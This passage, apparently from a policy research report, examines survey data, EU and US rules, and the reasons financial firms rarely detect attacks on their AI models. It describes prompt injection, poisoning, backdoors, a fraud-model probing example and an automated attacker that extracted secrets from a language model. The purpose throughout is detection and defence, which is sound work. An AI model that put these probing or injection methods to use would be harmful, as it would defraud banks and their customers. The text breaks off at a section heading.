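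Of the UK firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems. Leakage testing presumably means checking whether a system gives away confidential information. A firm that had never tried to extract secrets from its own chatbot would be unlikely to recognise a customer doing so, although the testing does not itself detect attacks. Ongoing monitoring could include attack detection, or it could cover only accuracy and costs.

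Many of these firms now use systems that attackers could target through text. Of those that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reports no separate figure for prompt-injection detection.

In a worldwide survey by the University of Cambridge, 48% of respondents named "adversarial AI" as a top concern, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). In machine learning research, "adversarial" usually refers to attacks on models, but its meaning here is less clear. The business school presents the figure alongside the cyber risk that comes through software engineering, and says the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model reinforces the concern. At least some respondents were probably thinking of attacks that use AI.

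Financial authorities also took part in the research for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), so it is uncertain whether the 48% describes financial firms alone. The figure also measures only concern, and respondents who are concerned may or may not have controls in place.

### The figures side by side

The table gives each question in the form in which the survey's results or press coverage describe it.

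| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Base of the percentage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Published February 2026 | 69 of 80 supervised market firms | Which security measures the firm applies to AI | No percentage published | Intrusion detection "rarely mentioned" |
| Luxembourg | June to August 2024 | 461 of 537 institutions | Whether the firm has taken measures against AI-specific vulnerabilities and attacks | 231 institutions using, trying or planning to try AI | 54% yes, 16% no, 24% not applicable, 6% don't know |
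| Luxembourg, concrete uses only | June to August 2024 | Same survey | Same question | Respondents with AI in production or development | 75% yes, 12% no, 10% not applicable, 3% don't know |
| EU securities firms | June to August 2025 | 728 responses, voluntary | Challenges and risks in using AI | Probably 342 firms | 46% named cyber risks |
| UK, concern | Published October 2026 | 196 firms | Risk of AI-related cyber threats being exploited at scale | Respondents to the question | 57% high or severe now, 80% within one to three years |
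| UK, controls | Published October 2026 | 105 firms that completed the full survey | Governance and controls for AI | Apparently the 105 firms | 94% had policies; about half reported monitoring, leakage testing or reviews |
| Worldwide | Published April 2026 | Financial firms and authorities | Top concerns about AI | Respondents | 48% named adversarial AI |

The percentages fall as the questions move from policies to particular controls, at least within the UK survey. The table as a whole is not good evidence of a single trend, because each row has different firms, dates and wording. Even surveys in the same series can be hard to compare. The share of UK respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 86% in 2026, but the regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed.

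### Who answers, and on whose behalf

All these figures are self-reported, and in France and Luxembourg firms were reporting to their own regulators. The Luxembourg questionnaire asked for contact details, although the published results are anonymous. A firm may be reluctant to tell its supervisor that it has no protection against an attack described in the question, which probably inflates the number of firms reporting measures. The same pressure makes the French result more convincing, because few firms claimed to detect intrusions even though doing so might have impressed their regulator.

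An employee may also give a wrong answer honestly. Write s for the true share of firms with detection, u for the share of those firms that report it, and v for the share of other firms that report it by mistake. The share in the survey is then

s × u + (1 − s) × v.

If 5% of firms report that they detect attacks on their AI systems, the true share could be 20% or zero. It would be 20% if only one in four firms with detection recognised it as such and no firm claimed it by mistake. It would be zero if all the firms reporting detection had misunderstood the question. A regulator could narrow this range by asking a few firms to show what their detectors had recorded.

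The surveys also lack details on some firms and some uses of AI. In Luxembourg, institutions could choose whether to describe individual uses of AI, and only 168 did. Linklaters reports that the EU questionnaire asked each firm for three main uses, chosen for their effect on clients or their cost savings. A bank with a new chatbot, a document search tool and a coding assistant might leave out a fraud model it has run for ten years, even though thieves would have more reason to attack that model. In the UK, 91 of the 196 firms did not complete the full survey. If firms with better controls were more willing to answer the detailed questions, the real share with monitoring or testing is below half.

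Surveys also count a tiny fund manager and a national bank equally. More than half of the Luxembourg respondents had 20 or fewer employees, and 39% had no IT staff of their own. If nine firms have 1,000 customers each and no detector, and a tenth is a bank with 9 million customers and a good detector, then only 10% of the firms have detection, even though it covers 99.9% of the customers.

The French result is harder to explain this way because about half of the firms already using AI had at least 250 employees. If most of these large firms had reported detection, the AMF could hardly have concluded that firms rarely mentioned it.

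In a large financial group, the security team may not work for the company that receives the questionnaire. In Luxembourg, 46% of respondents outsourced their IT entirely to their group, and most data science teams were at group level. Suppose a foreign bank owns a fund manager, a payment firm and a small bank in Luxembourg, and one team at head office monitors the AI systems of all three. The survey could record three firms that have security measures, or three that don't know whether they do, depending on what the local staff know. Counting groups as well as companies would show how many separate security teams the answers describe.

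### Detection under another name

The way firms divide their work is the most likely reason for surveys to miss real detection. A bank's fraud team may link accounts that share a device or notice a string of declined payments just above a limit. These methods can expose a thief who is learning to evade the fraud model. But the team would record the case as card fraud, and a colleague answering a questionnaire about AI security may not think to mention it.

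Something similar can happen in trading. The French market infrastructures use AI to look for market abuse, and orders placed to mislead another firm's trading model can resemble spoofing, which market surveillance is designed to find. The trading platform may therefore detect an attack that the model's owner doesn't notice. A survey about each firm's own AI systems would not count this as detection.

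A fraud model can block a manipulated payment without anyone noticing the attack, so having one should not by itself count as attack detection. To count, a fraud team should at least be able to name a pattern that suggests someone is probing the model and show that analysts look for it.

### How far the claim of rare adoption holds

A survey published in early 2026 supports the narrow claim that few French securities and investment firms report detecting AI-specific intrusions. Accounting for the missing replies and small sample is unlikely to change "few" to "most". But the 69 firms included no stand-alone insurers or payment companies, and the banks among them took part as providers of investment services, which are not where most card fraud or loan applications arise. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the firms whose fraud and credit models outsiders can most easily probe.

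The broader claim that few financial firms of any kind have such detection is plausible but unproven. In Luxembourg's survey, which covers banks and payment firms, 66% of them reported security measures. The share that could detect an attack is at most 66%, but no published figure shows what it is.

Many financial firms report taking some steps to protect their AI. Three quarters of Luxembourg respondents with concrete uses of AI reported some measure against AI-specific attacks, and around half of the UK firms reported monitoring or leakage testing. These may be sensible choices for a firm with limited staff, since restricting what an AI agent can pay prevents losses whether or not anyone notices the attack. But if an attacker gets past the controls without causing an obvious loss, many firms may have nothing to alert them.

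## What do rules and supervisors ask of firms?

The clearest legal duty to detect attacks on AI is in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, but it does not apply until December 2027 and does not cover systems that detect fraud. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires EU financial firms to detect unusual activity in their computer systems, though it does not mention AI. Most other official texts, including the main American ones, are guidance. A supervisor may ask a firm why it ignored guidance, but ignoring it does not break the law.

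### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include some credit and insurance models. It requires their security to include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

The list in Article 15 does not name prompt injection, though it arguably covers hidden instructions as inputs designed to make a model err. Article 15 also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. That requirement is broad enough to include prompt injection.

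The words "where appropriate" make the duty to detect uncertain. Suppose a lender tells applicants only "approved" or "declined" and lets each person apply twice a year. It could argue that nobody can probe its credit model under those limits, so it doesn't need to look for suspicious sequences of applications. A supervisor might reply that several applicants could be working together, and Article 15 doesn't settle who is right. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the Act does little to explain these attacks or indicate what is appropriate, and suggests looking to the United States for answers until the EU gives more guidance.

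Monitoring a model for natural drift would not be enough to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, because the article covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws a similar distinction.

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider, but a bank that buys one is usually a "deployer", with fewer duties. This division complicates detection, because the provider has to build in the security measures, but the deploying bank receives the applications and can see which ones came from the same device.

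### Which financial uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists two kinds of financial use. One is evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for people's life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what falls inside and outside these categories:

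| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Producing a credit agency's scores for lenders | Yes |
| Assessing an application for life insurance | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Checking health insurance claims | No |
| Monitoring borrowers after they receive a loan, for internal risk purposes | No |
| Valuing collateral, if the system assesses only the asset | No |
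| Helping people fill in a credit application | No, if the system plays no part in the credit decision |

The two categories reflect how a decision could affect a person's life, which has little to do with how much a thief could gain by fooling the model. Fraud models are an obvious target, but Article 15 doesn't cover them. Models used for company loans or trading are also outside the two categories.

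A combined system could be an exception. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that if a system's broad purpose includes one high-risk use, the whole system counts as high-risk. A lender that used one system to predict both default and fraud would therefore probably have to protect all of it. If the lender used two separate systems, only the one that predicts default would be covered.

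The last row of the table also matters for detection, because the Commission's example includes assistants that tell applicants how specific answers may influence their chance of approval. A dishonest applicant could use such an assistant to learn the credit model's decision rule before submitting anything. Only the credit model would be high-risk, even though the signs of probing would be in the assistant's logs.

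### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for credit and insurance systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026).

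Even then, many models will be exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the requirements will apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 15. Lenders rebuild their models from time to time, so the exemption should cover fewer models over time. How quickly this happens will depend partly on whether supervisors treat ordinary retraining as a substantial modification.

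### What DORA requires firms to detect

DORA applies now and covers both a bank's fraud model and its credit model. Its Article 10, quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Detection*, requires firms to have and regularly test "mechanisms to promptly detect anomalous activities". Firms must also set alert thresholds and send automatic alerts to the staff who respond to incidents, as Advisera's *Article 10* shows.

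A binding EU technical standard, published on EUR-Lex, requires firms to have tools that raise alerts at least for the systems and data behind their critical or important functions. Firms must collect logs, information from business teams and users' reports of problems, and consider methods attackers commonly use. For each anomaly they detect, they must record its type, when it occurred and when they noticed it.

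The standard doesn't mention AI or define how unusual an activity must be. DORA does define an incident, as an unplanned event or series of events that "compromises the security of the network and information systems" and harms data or services. Some attacks on AI fit this definition much better than others:

- If a criminal uses a stolen password to change a model's weights, the case is clear, because someone has broken into a system and altered its data.
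- If customers file false disputes to corrupt training labels, they damage the integrity of the bank's data, but they use a channel the bank provides for disputes.
- If a thief adjusts payments until they pass the fraud model, every system works as designed, and the bank could reasonably call the result fraud instead of a security incident.

Two details of the standard support a broader reading. One criterion for starting an incident response is an "adverse impact detected" on the firm's transactions and operations, which does not require proof of a break-in. Firms must also analyse information from business teams, so a fraud analyst's report of payments clustered just below a limit could be part of the evidence.

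Other requirements help less than they seem to. Firms must have automated alerts for anomalies that affect the completeness and integrity of their data sources, but the standard requires only alerts based on predefined rules. Such rules can catch a missing file or an impossible date, but not a thief's $290 payment, because the data for that payment is complete and accurate. Firms must also test the source code of software before using it, including open-source code where feasible. A backdoor in a supplier's model would usually be in the weights, so a review of the code would not reveal it.

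DORA's reporting duty covers only major incidents, and its form has no category for attacks on AI. US banks must tell regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). Neither duty helps if the bank doesn't notice the attack or records it as ordinary fraud. The EU standard also requires firms to analyse patterns in recurring incidents. This could reveal that thirty small frauds exploited the same weakness in a model, but only if the firm had recorded the frauds as incidents.

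### The United States relies on guidance

The main US text on banks' models is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other bank regulators. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

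The guidance advises banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and to check whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. Such changes cause natural drift, and the guidance does not mention attackers. Like other performance monitoring, these checks could easily miss a backdoor.

The guidance accepts that a supplier may not give a bank the code, data or method behind its model. It recommends validating the model and monitoring its results, an approach that has the same weakness.

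The regulators also excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers ordinary fraud and credit models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must therefore work out many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

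Later in 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. (The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order published in October.) It applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and suggests stronger controls where failure or misuse would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

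The framework's sixteen components include cybersecurity, and examiners are also to consider whether a bank can detect and contain failures of an AI system or agent. An examiner could therefore ask how a bank would notice that an invoice had misled its payment agent. But these considerations are illustrative, and the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

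The U.S. Treasury's 2026 AI risk framework for financial firms and NIST's work are both voluntary. But NIST's report on adversarial machine learning and its draft Cyber AI Profile offer more help with attacks on AI than the bank regulators' model guidance does. A European lender could use these two NIST documents to decide which measures are "appropriate" under Article 15, although following them would not prove compliance.

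### The Financial Stability Board and Japan

The Financial Stability Board published its consultation on AI in finance on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. It proposed twelve "sound practices", which will bind firms only if national authorities turn them into rules. The Japanese Bankers Association, which broadly supports the draft, says it discusses prompt injection.

The association wants more practical detail, such as minimum expectations for monitoring AI and managing incidents, but not uniform binding requirements. It warns that equally strict controls on every use of AI could push staff towards tools their employer has not approved. It also wants AI suppliers to be more open about incidents and changes to their models. A bank that rents a language model can log its own prompts, but only the supplier can see whether someone tampered with the model's training.

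Japan's regulator has set no duty of this kind. The Financial Services Agency's *AI Discussion Paper* (2025) discusses cybersecurity for generative AI but does not list actions the agency expects from firms. The agency says that existing laws apply whatever technology a firm uses, and that it will revise them if necessary. It also warns firms that they risk being left behind if they don't adopt AI.

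### The 2026 statements on frontier AI

Supervisors' most urgent warnings in 2026 were about criminals using frontier AI to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the UK Treasury told firms to prepare for faster and more disruptive attacks. They called "detective" capabilities essential, but the steps they listed for firms fall under five other areas: governance, software vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. The statement adds no new expectations to existing rules on operational resilience.

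The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) has more on detection, suggesting continuous monitoring, detailed logs and checks for unusual behaviour so that firms can find intruders before they cause serious damage. It also recommends an inventory of systems that includes AI components, which a firm would need before it could monitor its models. The authorities present these as examples, not additional requirements. They describe DORA and the AI Act as a solid foundation, but they discuss only the part of the AI Act that covers developers of powerful general-purpose models, and they don't mention Article 15.

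Luxembourg's supervisor, the CSSF, similarly advises firms in *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* to look for abnormal behaviour, suspicious access and hidden traces of intruders, at least in their most critical systems. A team that did this well might catch someone changing a model's file, but it would be monitoring accounts and machines, not loan applications.

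*When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes frontier AI both as a tool for attackers and as a way to detect threats faster. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

### The instruments compared

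| Text | Does it cover attacks on AI by name? | Does it require detection? | Whom does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, but not prompt injection | Where appropriate | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| DORA and its technical standard | No | Yes, of anomalous activity in general | EU financial firms, now |
| US model-risk guidance | No | No, it recommends monitoring performance | Nobody |
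| OCC examiner framework | It refers to misuse and cybersecurity | No, but examiners may ask about detecting failures | Nobody, it guides examiners |
| NIST's draft profile | Yes | No, it recommends detection | Nobody |
| UK joint statement | No | It calls for detection of AI-driven attacks | Nobody beyond existing rules |
| European Supervisory Authorities' statement | No | No, it suggests ways to detect intruders | Nobody beyond existing rules |
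| Financial Stability Board consultation | Yes, at least prompt injection | No | Nobody |
| Japanese discussion paper | It discusses security risks of generative AI | No | Nobody beyond existing laws |

No text in the table both binds firms today and refers specifically to attacks on AI.

### Would a specific duty help?

Supporters of general rules can argue that a firm already has to manage these risks, whatever the law calls them. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that US examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical because generative AI and agents are changing fast, but that banks must still face the risks.

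A detailed list of attacks can become outdated. Article 15, which the EU adopted in 2024, doesn't explicitly mention prompt injection, one of the main threats to the agents that banks have since deployed. DORA's term "anomalous activities" is vague enough to include future attacks.

The opposing view is that firms and supervisors can overlook what a rule doesn't mention. A bank can monitor its logins, network and files, show its supervisor the alerts, and reasonably believe it has met DORA's detection duty, though it may never have examined a sequence of loan applications. Some US officials want more explicit rules, at least for agents. Federal regulators left agents out of their guidance, but Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

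The French survey gives this view some support. DORA had applied for more than a year when the AMF published the results, yet few firms reported detecting AI-specific intrusions. If the general duty had been enough, more firms should have reported detecting them, unless firms detect such attacks under another name or had little AI worth attacking.

Firms might not follow a specific duty either. The CSSF found that a considerable number of firms in Luxembourg do not review their network safeguards as often as the rules require, although those reviews are much better understood than detecting attacks on models. A bank could also comply with a rule requiring a detector by installing one that produces more false alerts than its staff can read.

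A narrower duty would avoid part of this problem. Supervisors could require firms to keep the inputs, scores and model versions behind important decisions, and to run a staged attack to show what their staff would notice. Such a rule would not depend on a list of known attacks or on any particular detector. Firms would have to pay for storage and testing, and they would need to protect the records, which would contain customers' data and could help a thief copy the model.

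Some changes would not need a new law. European supervisors could state that DORA's "anomalous activities" include attempts to probe or manipulate a model through ordinary payments and applications. The Commission could add attacks on AI to the incident form. Neither step would make detectors more accurate, but a bank would at least have to consider whether such attacks had occurred before reporting none.

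## Why do so few firms report detecting these attacks?

Regulators have seldom asked firms why they don't look for attacks on their AI systems, and the AMF gives no reasons for the French result. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what firms say about their AI in general and from interviews in other industries. Seven explanations are plausible, and several could be true of the same firm. They rank roughly as follows, from the best supported to the least:

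| Explanation | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The AI matters too little to be worth the expense | Strong for investment firms, weak for lenders and payment firms |
| No single team is responsible | Fairly strong for large firms |
| Products are immature and alerts have no shared format | Fairly strong for statistical detectors, weak for simple checks |
| Fraud teams catch attacks under another name | Moderate, mainly for banks and payment firms |
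| Skills are scarce | Moderate, as a contributing cause |
| Suppliers hold the models | Moderate for backdoors and poisoning, weak for other attacks |
| Budgets went to AI-enabled attacks in 2026 | Weak |

### Other industries have the same gap

Interviews suggest that the gap extends beyond finance, so features peculiar to finance, such as its regulation or its separate fraud teams, probably don't explain it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including two banks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. All 28 said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried most about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

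Three years later, *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reported interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers, most of them outside finance. Some tracked their models' accuracy, but none monitored them for attacks, and only one had tested a model for weaknesses to attack before release. The researchers recruited through a freelancing site, so they may have missed staff at companies with large security teams.

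In 2020 only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, though awareness has probably grown since then. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers had left prompt injection and data poisoning off their list of risks to discuss, but participants kept bringing them up. These participants had experience with language models and were talking about AI tools used inside their own centres. The interviews don't establish whether the participants' employers monitor other AI systems for attacks, so they can't show whether finance is now ahead or behind.

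### Low stakes

French firms told the AMF that 63% of their AI uses had a low potential impact on the company, 27% a medium one and 10% a high one. Of the 106 uses they described in detail, 83% were internal tools, such as translation and drafting, with no specific connection to financial activities, and only 1% applied directly to providing investment services. Across the EU, ESMA found that 87% of uses were internal.

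Many of these uses would not justify the cost of a detector. Suppose a detector costs $200,000 a year, with $150,000 for a specialist and $50,000 for software and storage. If each attack it stops would have cost the firm $500, it has to stop 400 attacks a year to pay for itself. A large card issuer might face that many, but a fund manager that uses AI to summarise reports would not. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 53% of financial firms in its worldwide survey spent less than $100,000 a year on AI. This detector would cost those firms more than twice what they spend on AI.

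Practitioners in other industries give similar reasons for not worrying. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with AI, 5% of them in finance and insurance. Those who considered poisoning or evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the data. They may well have been right, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners' low concern may reflect a small attack surface, because companies give few outsiders access to their models.

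Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations had more protective measures if someone had already got around their AI, if they expected an attack, or if they had used AI for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Firms therefore seem to respond to the risk they perceive. But a firm that never looks for attacks is unlikely to find any, which may partly explain its low concern.

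Attackers can also reach internal systems. Only the bank's own staff use the invoice agent in the earlier example, but outsiders write the invoices it reads. The EU survey also counted 86 chatbots and 34 systems for checking customers' identities, and identity checks account for the best-documented losses.

Individual firms may also have important systems that the French percentages don't show. Respondents reported more than 1,000 AI uses, or about 16 per firm that used AI. If 10% were high-impact, each of these firms would have between one and two on average. The ratings also measure importance to the company, which may differ from what a thief could gain.

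Lenders and payment firms have more at stake, so low stakes can explain why a French fund manager has no detector, but not why a card issuer would have none. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of financial firms had at least piloted AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. In Luxembourg, the BCL found that detecting fraud and money laundering was the most common use of AI at payment and e-money institutions.

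### Divided responsibility

Suppose thieves use 40 stolen cards to buy gift cards from one online shop in one week. On each card, the bank's model blocks a payment of $480, then one of $430, and lets one of $390 through. Three teams at the bank could notice this pattern.

The fraud team receives 40 complaints. It refunds $15,600, replaces the cards and closes 40 cases of card fraud. Each case file contains the disputed payment, but perhaps not the two blocked attempts before it.

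The model risk management team checks the model's detection rate each month. The model normally catches 1,600 of 2,000 attempted frauds a month, or 80%. The thieves add 120 attempts, of which the model blocks 80, so the rate falls to 1,680/2,120, or 79.2%. Because the blocked attempts partly offset the successful ones, the rate falls by less than one percentage point, and nobody investigates.

The security operations centre notices nothing because the payments reach the bank through the card network like any others, nobody has broken into an account, and the centre's tools don't record the model's scores.

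The bank's combined records contain the same three amounts on 40 cards, all at one shop, and the last payment on each card passes. An analyst with access to the disputes, blocked attempts and scores would probably recognise that someone was looking for the model's limit. The fraud team could then search for more cards, and the model team could keep the payments out of the training data until their labels were correct. The security team could open an incident and warn other banks. But this depends on it being someone's job to combine the records.

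Mink and colleagues found that companies often had not made clear who was responsible for defending a model. Machine learning and security teams worked separately and communicated little. One participant, a data science manager in banking, expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. But clients could legitimately query those models, and the researchers point out that a dishonest client could use those queries to extract data.

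The work is hard to assign because it involves many jobs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists eight groups that may share responsibility for reducing the risks, from data engineers to compliance officers. In Luxembourg, 36% of data science teams report to the IT department, 17% to a business line and 13% to both, according to the BCL. The rest report to others, such as a group-wide AI function or senior management.

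The main evidence against this explanation also comes from Luxembourg, where 81% of firms using or trying AI involved their information security staff in overseeing it. That is much closer cooperation than Mink and colleagues found. However, involvement could mean only approving a new tool once. Of the same firms, 71% had not changed their development process to suit AI, including 45% of those with AI in production or development. Their security teams may be applying the same checks to a credit model as to any other software.

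The division of work among staff is probably the best explanation for why some banks with valuable models and capable staff have no attack detection, though most of the direct evidence comes from outside finance. It applies mainly to large firms, because a small fund manager may have nobody to divide the work between.

### Immature products and no shared format for alerts

Banks can choose among many established products for monitoring logins, but in 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues described machine learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts, who could not see how the systems were operating. They also wanted detection rules that analysts could easily share. In ordinary security, analysts often write rules in a common format called Sigma, so that one firm can use a rule written at another.

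Suppose a bank writes a rule that raises an alert when an applicant is rejected three times in a month, reapplies with a higher stated income each time and is then approved. Another bank can't use the rule if it keeps only the final version of each application, or if it stores the rejected versions without recording which account sent them. A vendor would have to adapt its detector to each bank's records, which would make the detector more expensive. MITRE's ATLAS now provides shared descriptions of attacks on AI, but software can't run a description as a detection rule.

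The people Mink and colleagues interviewed also lacked defences ready for production. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. This mismatch may be part of the problem. Where attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than a bank can handle.

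Firms that buy a product may not use it. A consultant told Karaosman and colleagues that financial institutions often pay for AI modules bundled with their security software and then leave many functions disabled or confined to testing. These modules look for ordinary threats, but a detector of attacks on AI sold in the same way could easily go unused too.

But some useful checks don't require a mature product. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that adapted its methods over hundreds of rounds to try to make a language model reveal secrets in its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate software filter, which checked each reply against fixed rules before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Firms can also use each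 blocked reply as an alert.

Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, whose tools they recommend for verifying such defences. The filter's task was also fairly easy, because the developers knew which secrets to look for. A bank does not know in advance what a manipulated loan application looks like, but it can run a similar check on an agent's payments by using its suppliers' account numbers. The lack of mature products helps explain why banks don't have statistical detectors, but not why they would fail to review the actions that simple rules block.

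### Attacks that fraud teams already catch

Firms may be catching more attacks than they report because their staff call them something else. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users test different comments to find out what triggered a company's spam and abuse filters, then share the results. The participant mentioned this AI-specific intrusion only when asked about a different attack, one that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

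The same probably happens at banks, whose fraud teams would record such a case as card fraud. Ordinary monitoring of a model's accuracy may also reveal some attacks, but Mink and colleagues point out that by then the damage would be done.

This explanation fits the French survey less well. Only 6% of the uses that firms described to the AMF were in compliance and the prevention of money laundering, the category that includes fraud monitoring, so most respondents probably didn't have fraud operations large enough to hide many detected attacks. The explanation is more convincing for retail banks and payment firms, but no survey has measured how many of their fraud cases involve someone probing a model.

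### Scarce skills

In the EU survey, 29% of all firms and 34% of large firms named a lack of skills and resources as a challenge with AI. Large firms presumably employ more specialists but may also attempt harder projects. French firms ranked the lack of expertise and staff third among the risks of AI, and only 3% thought their employees had a comprehensive understanding of how AI systems work. In Luxembourg, about a quarter of firms using or trying AI struggled to recruit data scientists locally.

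Detecting attacks on a model takes knowledge of both machine learning and security, and few people have both. Of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% reported knowledge of security, and 17% reported knowledge of both fields and of attacks on machine learning. Bank staff told Karaosman and colleagues that hiring people with both backgrounds was nearly impossible.

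People who build models may not think of attacks at all. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* cites an earlier study in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning. But they surveyed only 12 people and made six comparisons. The results for security, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests, which requires a value below about 0.008.

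Scarce skills probably delay firms that have decided to act, but they don't explain why so few have decided to. The regulators asked about AI skills in general, so a firm that lacks people to build a chatbot would have given the same answer as one that lacks people to defend it. More than two thirds of EU firms did not report a shortage. Some detection also needs little expertise. A fraud analyst could find the 40 cards in the earlier example with a database query, if someone asked for the search.

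### Dependence on suppliers

According to ESMA, outside companies developed 57% of the AI models that EU securities firms use, and 62% of firms rely only on commercial cloud services. In France, 86% of the generative AI models are commercial products.

Some firms expect the supplier to handle security. One respondent told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the organisation rented its machine learning and expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 38% of regulators held the financial firm mainly accountable for AI, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers agreed. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide accountability case by case, which could leave each expecting the other to look for attacks.

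What a firm can detect depends on how it obtains the model. The cloud figure says little about this, because a bank that runs its own model on a rented server can still record every input and inspect the weights. It has less information if it sends requests to a supplier's model, and less again if it buys a finished product that the supplier runs:

| Signal | Bank's own model on a rented server | Supplier's model, used through the bank's software | Finished product run by the supplier |
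|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the supplier provides logs |
| Customer or employee behind each request | Yes | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Documents added to the prompt | Yes | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Activations inside the model | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Weights and original training data | Yes, if the bank trained it | No | No |
| The same attacker's attempts on other banks | No | No, but the supplier may see them | No, but the supplier may see them |

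Without activations and training data, a customer of a hosted model can't run the backdoor checks that depend on them. The customer also may not notice when the model changes. One participant in the study by Karaosman and colleagues said when a new tool arrives, nobody tells staff when it was last retrained or how anyone measures its performance.

A firm that rents its model can still detect many attacks that arrive through its own channels. If a bank's software passes messages to a rented language model, the bank knows which customer wrote each one and can look for a series of similar attempts. The supplier may see only one client, the bank, sending thousands of requests. In the EU survey, almost half of the generative AI use cases gave the model retrieved documents to draw on, and 15% involved training the model further. The firm usually controls those documents and training examples, so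 it can check them for tampering.

Large firms and banks also depend less on suppliers than the average suggests, since both groups develop 59% of their models themselves. Dependence on suppliers is a good explanation for why firms don't look for poisoning or backdoors in rented models, but it doesn't explain well why a bank would fail to notice someone probing a fraud model it built itself.

### Budgets drawn to AI-enabled attacks

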